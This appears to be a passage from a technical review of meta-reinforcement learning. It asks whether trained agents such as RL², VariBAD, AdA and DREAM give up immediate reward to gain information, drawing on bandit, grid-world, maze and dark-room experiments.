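Without changing the arms, an experimenter can charge a fee to see payoffs and measure how much the agent will pay for information. With five pulls left, an ideal agent should pay up to 13.55 to see arm 11's payoff, because pulling arm 11 and looking earns 20.55 before the fee, while never looking earns 7.0. With two pulls left, the limit falls to 2.75. The fee also helps show whether the agent pulls arm 11 out of habit, since pulling it without paying to look loses 0.85 and teaches the agent nothing. Krueger and colleagues note that exploring a seemingly worse arm in a bandit makes sense only if the agent also pays to see the result.

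### Time limits, penalties and discounting

Even without an explicit penalty, exploration can reduce reward when an episode has a time limit, because it uses steps the agent could have spent earning it. A penalty for each step, like ICPE's −1, makes a long search worse than a short one. In the mazes that Stadie and colleagues also used, hitting a wall carried a penalty, so under the cumulative objective an agent lost reward when it hit walls while learning the layout.

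Exploration can still have drawbacks under the final-episode objective. In Krazy World, an exploratory episode ends if the agent steps on a deadly square. The agent loses no reward that counts in training, but it loses the chance to learn anything else in that episode.

Discounting may also penalize exploration. In Beck and colleagues' formula, discounting restarts in each episode, so a long exploratory episode does not make later rewards count for less. In E-RL², it continues across episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes after 100 exploratory steps counts for only about 37% as much. If all episodes have a fixed length, the agent can't change this delay, so discounting adds no penalty for exploring. If an episode can end early, each additional exploratory step reduces the value of all later rewards.

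These indirect losses of reward make it hard to interpret one of the largest meta-RL experiments, reported in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, DeepMind, 2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in simulated 3D worlds where hidden rules determine what happens when objects come together. In training, each lifetime consisted of one to six attempts, called trials, at the same task. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent keeps its memory from one to the next. The agent earns reward only while it meets its goal, so it may lose reward whenever it spends time experimenting.

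AdA builds on the set-up of Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, in which reward from every trial counts. Its automated curriculum uses only the last trial to estimate how much the agent still has to learn from each task, and favours the tasks with the most left to learn. This selects tasks at the limit of what the agent can do after adapting, but does not make reward from earlier trials count for any less.

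On over 80% of the new test tasks, AdA did better on its last trial when it had more trials. The team describes AdA's early trials as "hypothesis-driven exploration", in which it tries different combinations of objects until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. It then repeats the solution more efficiently in later trials. When the team raised the maximum number of training trials from 6 to 24, performance in later trials improved further, which the team attributes partly to better exploration.

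None of this shows that AdA gave up reward in its early trials. An agent that does not know which objects to combine can earn reward only by trying some, so experimenting may also be the best way to earn reward immediately. The team's main results are scores on the last trial, which show that the agent improved but not how much reward, if any, it gave up in earlier trials to do so.

The closest evidence is a test with only one trial, in which AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single trials. The interpretation depends on whether AdA could tell how many trials it had. If it could, an ideal agent would have had no reason to give up reward in that trial, so the result does not show how AdA behaves when more trials follow. If it could not, it would have behaved the same way in the first trial of a longer lifetime, and the result suggests that it gave up little or no reward there. A direct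 test would compare AdA's first-trial reward when it expects one trial and when it expects eight.

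## Bandit experiments with an informative arm

In a bandit, an observer can calculate each arm's expected reward from the agent's past pulls, and so check whether the agent chose an arm with a lower expected reward than another. The two papers that introduced RL² tested it on bandits, but most of their results are totals of reward or regret, which can show that an agent learned quickly but not that it gave up reward to learn. The exception is the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, in which the agent gives up reward on a single, identifiable pull.

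### Independent arms

Wang and colleagues started with two arms and drew each arm's payoff probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained a network of 48 recurrent units, froze its weights, and tested it on 300 new bandits of 100 pulls. The trained agents had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher than the Gittins index. Without the reward input, agents did no better than chance.

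Wang and colleagues trained agents with 100 randomly chosen combinations of learning rate and discount factor, picked the five that did best on half of the test bandits, and plotted only those five agents' results on the other half. Using different bandits for selection and plotting keeps lucky draws during selection from inflating the plotted results. But the curves still show how meta-RL performs with good settings rather than in a typical training run.

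A good agent has to give up some immediate reward in this bandit. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the Gittins index combines an arm's expected reward with the value of the information from pulling it, so an arm with a lower expected reward can have the higher index. Suppose the agent knows that one arm gives a reward of 1 60% of the time and has never tried the other. The untried arm has an expected reward of 0.5, so trying it gives up 0.1. If the trial is rewarded, the arm's expected reward rises to 2/3 and the agent should stay with it. Otherwise it falls to 1/3 and the agent should go back to the known arm. The trial therefore adds an expected ½ × (2/3 − 0.6) = 1/30 to each later pull, which outweighs the initial loss if more than three pulls remain after it.

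An agent that gives up immediate reward to pull an arm gains information, but it is also trying an arm that may be the best one. Its choices don't show whether it pulled the arm for the information or for the chance of a higher reward, because the same pull provides both.

Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls, again drawing every payoff probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

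| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
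| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The greedy column is the most useful for our question. Duan and colleagues started the greedy method with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss on each arm, which matches the true distribution of payoffs. It therefore always pulls the arm with the highest expected immediate reward and never gives up reward to gather information. Apart from chance and tie-breaking, an agent can earn more than the greedy method only by sometimes pulling an arm with a lower expected immediate reward.

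With ten pulls, RL² earned only 0.1 to 0.3 more than the greedy method, so those bandits gave an agent little reason to give up immediate reward. The best of 50 arms pays about 98% of the time on average, but ten pulls are too few to find it, so a sensible agent settles for a decent arm. Thompson sampling did barely better than random choice there, because with so many untried arms, one of them nearly always has the highest sampled payoff.

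With 100 pulls, RL² earned 3.9 to 6.9 more total reward than the greedy method, and with 500 pulls it earned 21.0 to 37.5 more. So the longer bandits required giving up some immediate reward, and the RL² agents evidently gave it up. But the sacrifice was spread over many pulls, and Duan and colleagues report total reward, not individual choices. None of their bandits had an arm that the agent knew in advance would give low reward and reveal something about the other arms.

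*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) repeated the five-armed experiment with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. Its version of RL² earned 76.9 over 100 pulls and 392.1 over 500, with standard errors of 0.6 and 2.5. Both scores are below the original results, so small differences in the table mean little.

The gap between RL² and the Gittins index is much larger with 50 arms and 500 pulls, at 24.8. Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it did as well as the Gittins method. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. They attribute the gap to the training algorithm, but the discount factor may also have contributed. It was 0.99, so a reward on the 500th pull counted for less than 1% as much as one on the first, while the test counted all rewards equally. Training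 therefore gave the agent less reason to explore than the test did. Copying the Gittins method avoids both problems, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Correlated arms

Wang and colleagues also used several versions of their linked arms, whose payoff probabilities add up to one. In one version, the probabilities could be any pair with that sum. In the others, they were 0.1 and 0.9 (easy), 0.25 and 0.75 (medium) or 0.4 and 0.6 (hard). The researchers trained agents on each version and on independent arms, then tested every agent on every version.

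On linked arms, agents trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index and better than agents trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms. Agents trained on the easy or medium version also did well on the hard one, sometimes slightly better than agents trained on it. Agents trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the others.

These agents had clearly learned how the arms were related, but they never had to give up immediate reward to gain information. In the medium version, a win on the first pull raises the probability that the agent has found the better arm from 50% to 75%, and a loss lowers it to 25%, whichever arm the agent pulled. An ideal agent can therefore always pull the arm that is more likely to be the better one, and its low regret comes from quickly inferring which arm that is.

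In another experiment, the payoff probabilities of two linked arms changed during the lifetime, quickly in some lifetimes and slowly in others. The agent could tell only from its rewards which kind of lifetime it was in. It had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and the best learner with a fixed learning rate.

Wang and colleagues then fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model to the agent's choices. In this standard model from psychology, a learner corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of each error. The fitted fraction was higher in lifetimes with fast changes, so the agent relied less on old evidence when it went out of date sooner. An agent that values information properly needs this ability, but here again the agent gave up no reward to get the evidence.

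### The informative arm

In the eleven-armed bandit, arm 11 reveals the target, but pulling it first gives up 0.85 in expected reward. Wang and colleagues again trained a 48-unit network. The trained agent pulled arm 11 once, then pulled the target for the rest of the lifetime.

UCB did worse than Thompson sampling because it tries every arm once before it repeats any. With eleven arms and only five pulls, UCB never returns to the target arm, even if it finds it. Its expected total is therefore at most 7.0, compared with 20.55 for the trained agent.

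Language models can also carry out posterior sampling. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built agents in which one language model proposes a hypothesis about the task, another acts as if it were true, and a third updates the agent's beliefs after the episode. If the models carry out these steps accurately, the agent would skip arm 11 for the same reason Thompson sampling does.

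Wang and colleagues gave the network each reward as a one-hot code, in which every possible payoff has its own input, so the network only had to learn which arm each input stood for, not how to tell 0.2 from 0.3 on a scale. It still needed to know its last action, because a payoff of 1 from arm 11 means that arm 10 is the target, while the same payoff from arm 4 means only that arm 4 is not.

They also used a starting weight of 1 for the entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices during training. Early in training, a network that cannot yet use the clue loses 0.85 by pulling arm 11 and gains nothing later. The bonus probably helped the network keep trying arm 11 until it could use the clue.

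By a rough calculation, at a discount factor of 0.8, pulling arm 11 first earns more than choosing randomly among the other ten arms if the network then picks the target on more than about 19% of its later pulls. Random choice would pick the target 10% of the time. To earn more than the best possible search without arm 11, the network has to pick the target on more than about 41% of its later pulls. RL² does not always learn to use the informative arm this way, even when that arm is always in the same position.

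The bonus cannot explain why the agent settled on arm 11, because it favours variety rather than information, and its weight had fallen to zero by the end of training.

This is the clearest case among these bandits of giving up reward for information, because an agent trained on reward has no other reason to pull arm 11. Arm 11 never gives a reward above 1, which is the lowest reward any other arm gives. In the independent bandits, an agent could pull an untried arm because it might be the best one, but arm 11 can't be the best.

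Training on reward could favour that first pull only through its effect on the next four pulls, so the pull is not incidental. The agent also pulled arm 11 only once, which counts against an attraction to the arm itself.

The agent may still be acting out of habit. The target arm always gave a reward of 5, each lifetime had five pulls, and the informative arm was always arm 11, so an agent could reproduce the ideal policy with twelve fixed rules. One rule is to start with arm 11, ten more match each of its possible rewards to the arm to pull next, and the last is to repeat any arm that gives 5. An agent following these rules never compares the reward it gives up with the value of the information it gains. Training selected the rules because the information was useful, but the agent might keep following them after the information stopped being useful.

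Some tests that would settle this are hard to run on the original network. For example, the network has no input for the target's payoff, so an experimenter who wanted to change that payoff to 3 would also have to vary it during training.

To test whether an agent seeks information or has only learned to pull arm 11, the experimenter would have to move the informative arm between lifetimes and show the agent where it was, perhaps through an extra input. If the arm moved at random without a marker, all eleven arms would look the same on the first pull, and the agent could not choose to give up reward for information.

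Wang and colleagues also tested only one lifetime length, whereas *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) varies the average time an agent spends on each three-armed bandit.

We also don't know how reliably training on reward produces this strategy, only that it can. Wang and colleagues write that all their figures average the best five of 100 randomly sampled settings, but they list a single learning rate and a single discount factor for this bandit. They don't report how many networks learned to use arm 11.

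### When training reduces exploration

Lidayan and colleagues trained recurrent agents on the easy version of the linked bandit, in which one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, with lifetimes of ten pulls. The agent could see how many pulls it had left. The researchers repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. The average number of arms the agent tried per lifetime fell as training went on, and so did regret.

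These numbers should start at the values for an agent that chooses at random, which tries both arms in 511 lifetimes out of 512 and has an average regret of 4. They should end at the values for an ideal agent, which stays with an arm until the results so far favor the other. The ideal agent tries the second arm in about 56% of lifetimes, mostly because it started on the worse arm, and has an expected regret of about 0.62.

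Lidayan and colleagues conclude that, early in training, agents overestimate the value of trying more arms. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that an untrained network chooses more or less at random and so nearly always tries both arms. The number of arms tried therefore does not show whether an agent overvalues information or does not value it at all. In this bandit, the extra pulls of the worse arm gave the agent no extra information, because pulling the better arm would have been equally informative.

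They then tried to correct the excess directly by giving the training algorithm, but not the agent, an extra reward based on how often the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. In one version, the extra reward on each pull was the discounted change in this count, with the count set to zero at the end of the lifetime. These extra rewards cancel each other out over the lifetime whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which strategy is best. Agents trained this way reached low regret sooner and still ended up with the optimal strategy.

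When Lidayan and colleagues used the count itself as the extra reward, the agents learned to stay with the first arm that gave a reward, even if it gave none afterwards. In one lifetime out of twenty, the first pull is on the worse arm and still gives a reward. An agent that stays with that arm loses an average of 0.8 reward per pull for the rest of the lifetime. It would also try fewer arms than an untrained agent, so a falling number of arms does not prove that an agent is learning to explore well.

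How much an agent explores is a poor sign of whether it explores on purpose, because the agent that explores most may have learned least. A better sign is how training changes the frequency of a particular informative action that lowers immediate reward. A network choosing at random would pull arm 11 first in about 9% of lifetimes, while the trained agent of Wang and colleagues usually did so. The same kind of training, for reward alone, made this useful action more common in their bandit and useless pulls less common in that of Lidayan and colleagues. Experimenters could make this comparison routinely by reporting how often the untrained network takes the informative action.

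Training can also remove exploration that an agent needs. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with lifetimes of 50 pulls, some by reinforcement learning and others to copy worked examples of UCB. The trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling on average, and still did well in bandits six times as long.

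Chen and colleagues examined the models' choices and found that, although the trained models had lower average regret than the original ones, they were more likely to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

They rewarded some of these models only for choosing the same arm as UCB, whatever the payoff. These models often beat UCB by playing a greedier version of its strategy, sometimes abandoning an arm after a few poor payoffs. Their remaining exploration was not instrumental in the relevant sense, because training did not reward them for later payoffs. They tried uncertain arms because UCB did, but someone who saw only their pulls could think they were seeking information to increase their payoffs.

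## Searching for a hidden goal in grid worlds and mazes

Experimenters usually study exploration in grid worlds and mazes by hiding a goal and watching how the agent looks for it. A trained agent may search one place after another without revisiting any, which looks more purposeful than a single pull of arm 11 in a bandit task. But the agent gives up reward by searching only if it could have earned more by doing something else in the meantime.

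### How VariBAD learns a belief

Computing exact beliefs and plans is infeasible in most tasks, so Zintgraf and colleagues designed VariBAD, which uses three neural networks to learn approximations of both.

The encoder is a recurrent network that takes in the states, actions and rewards so far. It describes the current task with a few numbers, together called m, and outputs a mean and a variance for each. A large variance means the agent is still unsure. The encoder does not output a probability for each possible task because the designer may have no list of tasks.

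The decoder takes m and predicts the rewards (and, in some tasks, the next states) for the whole lifetime, including steps the agent has not taken yet. This is possible in training because the algorithm has a record of the complete lifetime. Predicting the future makes the encoder infer facts about places the agent has not seen, for example that the goal must be in one of the cells it has not searched. If the decoder only had to reproduce the past, the encoder could store what happened without inferring anything more.

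The policy receives the current state and the encoder's means and variances, and chooses an action. The full objective is

E over tasks [ J + λ Σ ( E log p(lifetime | m) − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1}) ) ]

where J is the expected reward over the lifetime, q_t is the belief after step t, and the sum runs over all steps. The first term in the sum is higher when the decoder predicts the lifetime well. The KL term measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, so the encoder loses score by changing its belief without good reason. λ sets the weight of prediction against reward.

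In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train VariBAD's encoder and decoder only on prediction and its policy only on reward. The policy therefore gets no bonus for reducing uncertainty and learns to search only if searching raises its total reward. Without the decoder and the prediction objective, VariBAD would be much the same as RL².

### A goal in a five-by-five grid

Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD in a grid of 25 cells. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal can be anywhere except close to the start. The agent can move in four directions or stay still. It receives +1 for each step that ends on the goal and −0.1 for any other step. After 15 steps it returns to the start, and the goal stays in the same place. The agent was trained to maximize its reward over four such episodes.

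The researchers then ran the trained agents for six episodes and compared them with three hand-coded agents. One knew where the goal was, one was Bayes-optimal, and one used posterior sampling. The Bayes-optimal agent matched the informed agent from the second episode on, VariBAD did so from the third, and posterior sampling needed all six. The VariBAD scores are averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

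The decoder also let the researchers see what the agent believed. In an example run that they picked as representative, the predicted chance of reward fell to zero in each cell the agent had searched. Once the agent found the goal, the variances dropped close to zero.

One episode of exploration is enough for the Bayes-optimal agent to reach the goal in the second episode as quickly as an agent that knew where it was. Suppose the goal is never in the four cells nearest the starting corner, which leaves 21 possible cells. The first move can only reach an excluded cell, but each of the other 14 moves can enter a new possible cell, so seven remain for the second episode. A careful agent leaves the seven possible cells along the left edge and the top row. It can then check them all on one walk, reaching each by a shortest path.

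VariBAD found this exact solution in 4 of its 20 runs, and RL² in none. In the other runs, the cells they left unvisited did not all lie on a single shortest path, so both agents lost a few steps in the second episode. The search therefore does not depend on VariBAD's explicit belief. The belief helped more with memory, since RL²'s performance dropped after the fourth episode, the last one covered in its training, and VariBAD's did not.

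This search is very efficient, but the agent gives up no immediate reward to carry it out. At the start, each cell that could hold the goal has a 1 in 21 chance of holding it, so entering one has an expected reward of about −0.05, while staying still or returning to a searched cell gives −0.1. Whenever an unsearched cell is next to the agent, even an agent that cares only about the next step should enter it. When there is none, every move gives −0.1. The Bayes-optimal agent does better than a greedy one only because it chooses well between options with equal immediate reward and avoids ending up surrounded by cells it has already searched.

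Posterior sampling is the method that can give up reward here. It samples one possible goal location and keeps to it for the whole episode, so the agent stays on that cell even after finding it empty. If a neighboring cell is still unsearched, the agent earns less than it could and learns nothing by staying.

VariBAD's agent does not find the goal by wandering at random, which would keep taking it back to cells it had already searched. Training clearly selected against that. But a curious agent, rewarded only for finding out where the goal is, could follow the same route. Staying at the goal afterwards would be expected of either agent. An agent seeking the goal's reward would stay because leaving loses 1.1 per step, and a curious agent would have no reason to leave because there is only one goal to find.

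Suppose the starting cell gave a reward of 0.4 for each step the agent stayed there, so that searching meant giving up that reward. Over four episodes, staying would earn 24 and the search described above about 37, so an ideal agent should give up the certain reward and search. With only one episode, staying would earn 6 and searching 4, so it should stay.

### Mazes seen from the inside

Duan and colleagues tested RL² in mazes that the agent saw as first-person images. Each maze and target position was randomly generated, and the agent had two episodes in each. It received +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for each step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. The researchers trained it on 1,000 small mazes, then tested it on 1,000 new small ones and on larger ones, for up to five episodes. The table shows how often the agent reached the target and the average number of steps it took when it did.

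| Episode | Small mazes: steps | Small mazes: reached | Large mazes: steps | Large mazes: reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

The second episode was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the small mazes and 71.4% of the large ones. An agent that searched afresh in each episode would manage this about half the time, so RL² was using what it had found. But Duan and colleagues show that it sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. Its paths also got longer after the second episode, perhaps because training had never rewarded it for remembering a target beyond that point. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

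Some of these failures may come from limited memory. Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, used a network that can look back directly at earlier steps instead of carrying everything forward in its recurrent activity. Its average fell from 50.3 steps in the first episode to 34.8 in the second in small mazes, and from 140.5 to 105.9 in large ones. An agent that moved at random took about 188 steps in small mazes in both episodes. The comparison with RL² is rough because Mishra and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 per step instead of 0.04, and their figures for the recurrent agent are nearly identical to those of Duan and colleagues, who may have trained it with the larger penalty.

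As in the grid, the agent loses the same reward per step whether it searches, turns in circles or continues down a corridor it knows is empty, apart from a tiny penalty for hitting walls. Finding the target quickly is also the best way to limit the loss in the first episode, so an agent with only one episode would have much the same reason to search well.

The agent could give up reward for information only after seeing the target, by looking for a shorter route before going to it. Each extra step would immediately reduce its reward by 0.04, and each step the shorter route saved would add 0.04 in the second episode. Duan and colleagues do not report whether their agent ever did this, and average path lengths could not show it.

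### One-shot navigation

Wang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Mirowski and colleagues (2016) in which the maze never changes. The goal is in one of four alcoves and moves to a new one for each lifetime. Because the layout is fixed, the network can store it in its weights, and in a new lifetime it only has to learn which alcove holds the goal.

The recurrent agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which saw only the current image, did not improve. The recurrent agent's prediction of future reward rose well before the goal came into view, which suggests that it remembered where the goal was.

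If the goal is equally likely to be in any of the four alcoves, they are all equally good choices to check, and the agent has to look into an alcove to get any reward inside it. Wang and colleagues report that the goal was worth 10 points but not whether steps carried a penalty. A constant penalty would change nothing, for the same reason as in the other mazes. A search that never repeats an alcove would check 2.5 of them on average, but the reported step counts do not show how many the agent checked, so they are weaker evidence of systematic search than VariBAD's paths.

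### Dark rooms

The dark room task isolates the search for a hidden goal. Its basic design comes from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The agent is in an empty square room and sees only its own coordinates, so it can find the goal only by stepping on it and receiving a reward. In the standard version, the room is 9 by 9, the agent starts in the centre, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and 0 otherwise. A harder version has a 17 by 17 room and gives the reward only once.

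Since the agent can enter at most 20 new cells per episode, it has to remember across episodes where it has been. A perfect search takes four episodes, because the 80 cells around the centre divide into four blocks of 4 by 5, each with a corner next to the centre, and the agent can cover one block per episode without entering any cell twice.

In a dark room, too, the agent gives up no reward by searching, since every action has a reward of 0 until it reaches the goal. To test whether an agent will give up reward, a dark room needs some steps to have higher rewards than others before the agent finds the goal, as they do in versions with traps.

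Later papers use the dark room mainly to test memory and generalisation. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) and *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) both use a 10 by 10 room, with 80 goal positions for training and the other 20 for testing. The second paper also uses rooms of up to 40 by 20 cells, where the comparison methods barely improved from one episode to the next. Because the test goals are held out, an agent that is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks is a poor benchmark. It would be certain that the goal was not in any of the 20 test cells, and would enter one only on its way to another cell.

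The training method also affects what we can conclude from an agent's search. Laskin and colleagues recorded the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the next action in those histories, rather than to maximize reward. With its weights frozen, the transformer learned new tasks from less experience than the original algorithm needed. But like the language models that copied UCB, it could search because the algorithm it copied did, so even a perfect search would not show that it searches for the sake of later reward.

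### When the steps themselves pay differently

Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on multi-step problems where exploring can mean giving up immediate reward. They generated random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, where each state-action pair had its own average reward, and gave the agent 10 to 100 episodes of 10 steps. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 134.8 for a greedy method that always followed the best plan for the most probable MDP. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the greedy method earned 1,578.5.

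Beating the greedy method was good evidence of giving up immediate reward in the bandits, but it is weaker evidence here because the greedy method updated its beliefs only between episodes, while RL² could adjust at every step. Part of the gap may therefore come from faster learning. RL² also beat the methods that explore on purpose when there were few episodes, and Duan and colleagues think it did so by starting to exploit sooner. Each MDP had 140 unknown quantities, and 100 steps were too few to learn most of them, so an agent that gave up less reward to explore did better.

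## Detours to read a map or a sign

An agent searching a maze might step on the goal at any moment, but walking to a map earns no reward and helps only if the agent then uses the map. A map is therefore like the eleventh arm in the bandit of Wang and colleagues, except that the agent has to travel to reach it.

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built several tasks of this kind in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* to test their training method, DREAM. In each new task, the agent has one exploration episode followed by one or more exploitation episodes. Only reward from the exploitation episodes counts, so this is a final-episode objective.

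The experimenters also tell the agent its goal, such as which meal to cook. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains that a robot chef would otherwise have to find out by trial and error which meal to make, and this would complicate exploration unnecessarily. Since the goal can change from one episode to the next, the agent has to look for facts that would help with any goal, such as where all the ingredients are.

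### A circular dependence

RL² and VariBAD train exploration and exploitation end to end on the same task reward. In theory, this can produce the best possible policy, but Liu and colleagues argue that in practice training often gets stuck because learning each behaviour depends on the other. For example, training rewards a robot chef for looking in the cupboards only if it then cooks a better dinner, but the chef can't learn to cook with the ingredients until it finds them. Early in training, it does neither well. If it looks in every cupboard and still cooks badly, training makes it less likely to look again, which leaves it with even fewer chances to practise cooking.

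They illustrate this with a bandit in which each episode is a single action. In the exploration episode, one action reveals which task the agent is in, and the others reveal nothing. In the exploitation episode, exactly one action gives a reward of 1, and which one depends on the task.

Suppose there are eight actions and eight tasks. An agent that learned nothing from exploring guesses the rewarded action correctly one time in eight. An agent that took the revealing action does no better until it has learned what the clue means. It may do worse at first, because the clue comes in eight versions and the agent has to learn the right response to each one separately. The agent may then learn to favour a useless action and take the revealing one only when it picks an action at random. If it picks at random 10% of the time, it sees the clue about once in 80 trials.

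### Rewarding exploration separately

DREAM avoids this circular dependence by training separate exploration and exploitation policies with different rewards. It relies on a task ID, a unique number that the designers give to each training task. New tasks have no useful ID, so DREAM uses the IDs only during training.

The exploitation policy learns first what it would do if it already knew the task. A network called the encoder turns the task ID into a code, z, and the exploitation policy receives z along with its observations. In this way it can learn where the ingredients are in kitchen 17 without any exploration. Together, the encoder and the exploitation policy maximise

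E [ task reward ] − λ I(z; ID)

where I measures how much the code reveals about the ID, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. This penalty, known as an information bottleneck, pushes the encoder to drop facts that do not raise the reward. The code should keep the locations of the ingredients and discard the colour of the walls.

The exploration policy then learns to find out what the code contains. Another network, the decoder, looks at everything the agent has seen so far in the exploration episode, called τ, and estimates the probability q of each possible code. The reward for each exploration step is

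r_t = E [ log q(z | τ_{t+1}) − log q(z | τ_t) ] − c

where z is the code for the actual task and c is a small penalty for each step, usually 0.01. A step earns a high reward if it makes the true code look much more probable. In practice, the decoder outputs a single guess, and the reward is the reduction in its squared distance from the true code, minus c.

An agent that reads the same sign again gets only the penalty. The same is true if it watches a screen of random digits, because the digits contain no information about the code. The agent gets this reward at the step where it learns something, whereas the task reward comes only after it has used the information. This reward also does not depend on how well the exploitation policy performs.

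In a new task, the agent runs its exploration episode, the decoder turns what the agent saw into a code, and the exploitation policy uses that code. DREAM prepares the exploitation policy for this by training it on the decoder's codes in every other trial.

Other methods also separate exploration from exploitation. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) trains an exploration policy on the rewards that a second policy later earns, so exploration still depends on exploitation. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rewards exploration for information that identifies the task. Liu and colleagues object that such methods also collect information the agent does not need. They prove that an agent that fully optimises DREAM's separate objectives earns the same reward as one that knows the task from the start. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the ideal solution, that the exploration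 episode is long enough, and that the agent can reach every part of the environment.

### How much training the separate reward saves

They also compared how many samples DREAM and RL² need to learn to take the revealing action, in a version of the bandit where the agent has to perform a sequence of H actions. With |A| actions to choose from at each step and |M| tasks, and with actions chosen at random during training, the expected numbers grow as follows:

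DREAM: at most of order |A|^H log |A|^H

RL²: at least of order |A|^(2H) |M| log |A|^H

RL² therefore needs about |A|^H × |M| times as many samples. In the one-step bandit with eight actions and eight tasks, that is 64 times as many.

RL² needs a trial that includes both the clue and the rewarded action for every task. In a given trial, the chance of drawing a particular task, taking the revealing action and then choosing the rewarded action is 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 1 in 512. Collecting such a trial for all eight tasks takes about 1,390 trials on average. DREAM's decoder needs only one example of the revealing action and examples of each other action in two different tasks, which take a few dozen trials to collect.

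The theorem's standard is strict because it counts training until no further data could change which exploration action looks best. RL² may find the right action earlier and then lose it again. The theorem also covers only agents that store a separate value for each situation in a table, not neural networks. But when Liu and colleagues simulated the one-step bandit 1,000 times with ordinary ε-greedy training, they found the same pattern.

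End-to-end training can overcome this circular dependency. The RL² agent of Wang and colleagues learned from task reward alone to pull arm 11. The theorem suggests that such learning becomes rapidly harder as the number of actions needed to reach the information grows. Pulling arm 11 takes one action, while walking to a map takes many correct moves in a row.

### Buses, a map and a kitchen

Two of the tasks take place in a grid with a possible goal in each corner. The agent has 20 steps and loses 0.1 on each step until it reaches the goal, where it gains 1. Four coloured buses each carry the agent close to a different corner, and their destinations change from task to task, so there are 24 possible arrangements. An agent that knows the arrangement can take the bus that stops near its goal.

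One version adds grey buses, whose destinations also vary but are never useful. DREAM's agent ignored them, rode three of the coloured buses and inferred where the fourth went. This version has 576 combinations of coloured and grey arrangements, and Liu and colleagues trained on only 24 of them, so the agent had not memorised the tasks it was tested on.

The other version adds a map. When the agent touches the map, its observation includes the number that identifies the current arrangement, so it has to learn what each of 24 numbers means. DREAM's agent went to the map and then ended its exploration episode, but it also took one unnecessary bus ride.

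The map is attractive because it gives the same information as riding the buses, in fewer steps. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely and the decoder is ideal, the reward formula gives log 24, or about 3.18, for touching the map, before the penalty. Riding the buses earns the same total, with log 4 for the first, log 3 for the second, log 2 for the third and nothing for the fourth. The penalty of 0.01 per step adds little to the map's advantage, but training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, which favors getting the information sooner.

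The formula also shows that without the bottleneck, the code would include the destinations of the grey buses, and riding a grey bus would earn as much as riding a coloured one. When Liu and colleagues removed the bottleneck, the agent rode grey buses and ran out of time to try all the useful ones. Removing it made little difference in the tasks without such distractions.

DREAM was compared with E-RL², VariBAD and IMPORT, an end-to-end method that also uses task IDs during training. E-RL² and IMPORT earned no more than an agent that did not explore at all. They rarely visited the buses or the map during exploration, and walked to the goal afterwards. VariBAD learned more slowly, taking about 3 million steps to match E-RL² and IMPORT, while DREAM reached the best possible result in 1 million.

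Posterior sampling never visits the map because, whichever arrangement of the buses the agent samples, the best policy for that arrangement is to ride the one bus that goes to the goal. Thompson sampling never pulled arm 11 for the same reason. Liu and colleagues calculated that PEARL, which explores by posterior sampling, would fall short of the best possible reward even with exact probabilities and the best policy for every task.

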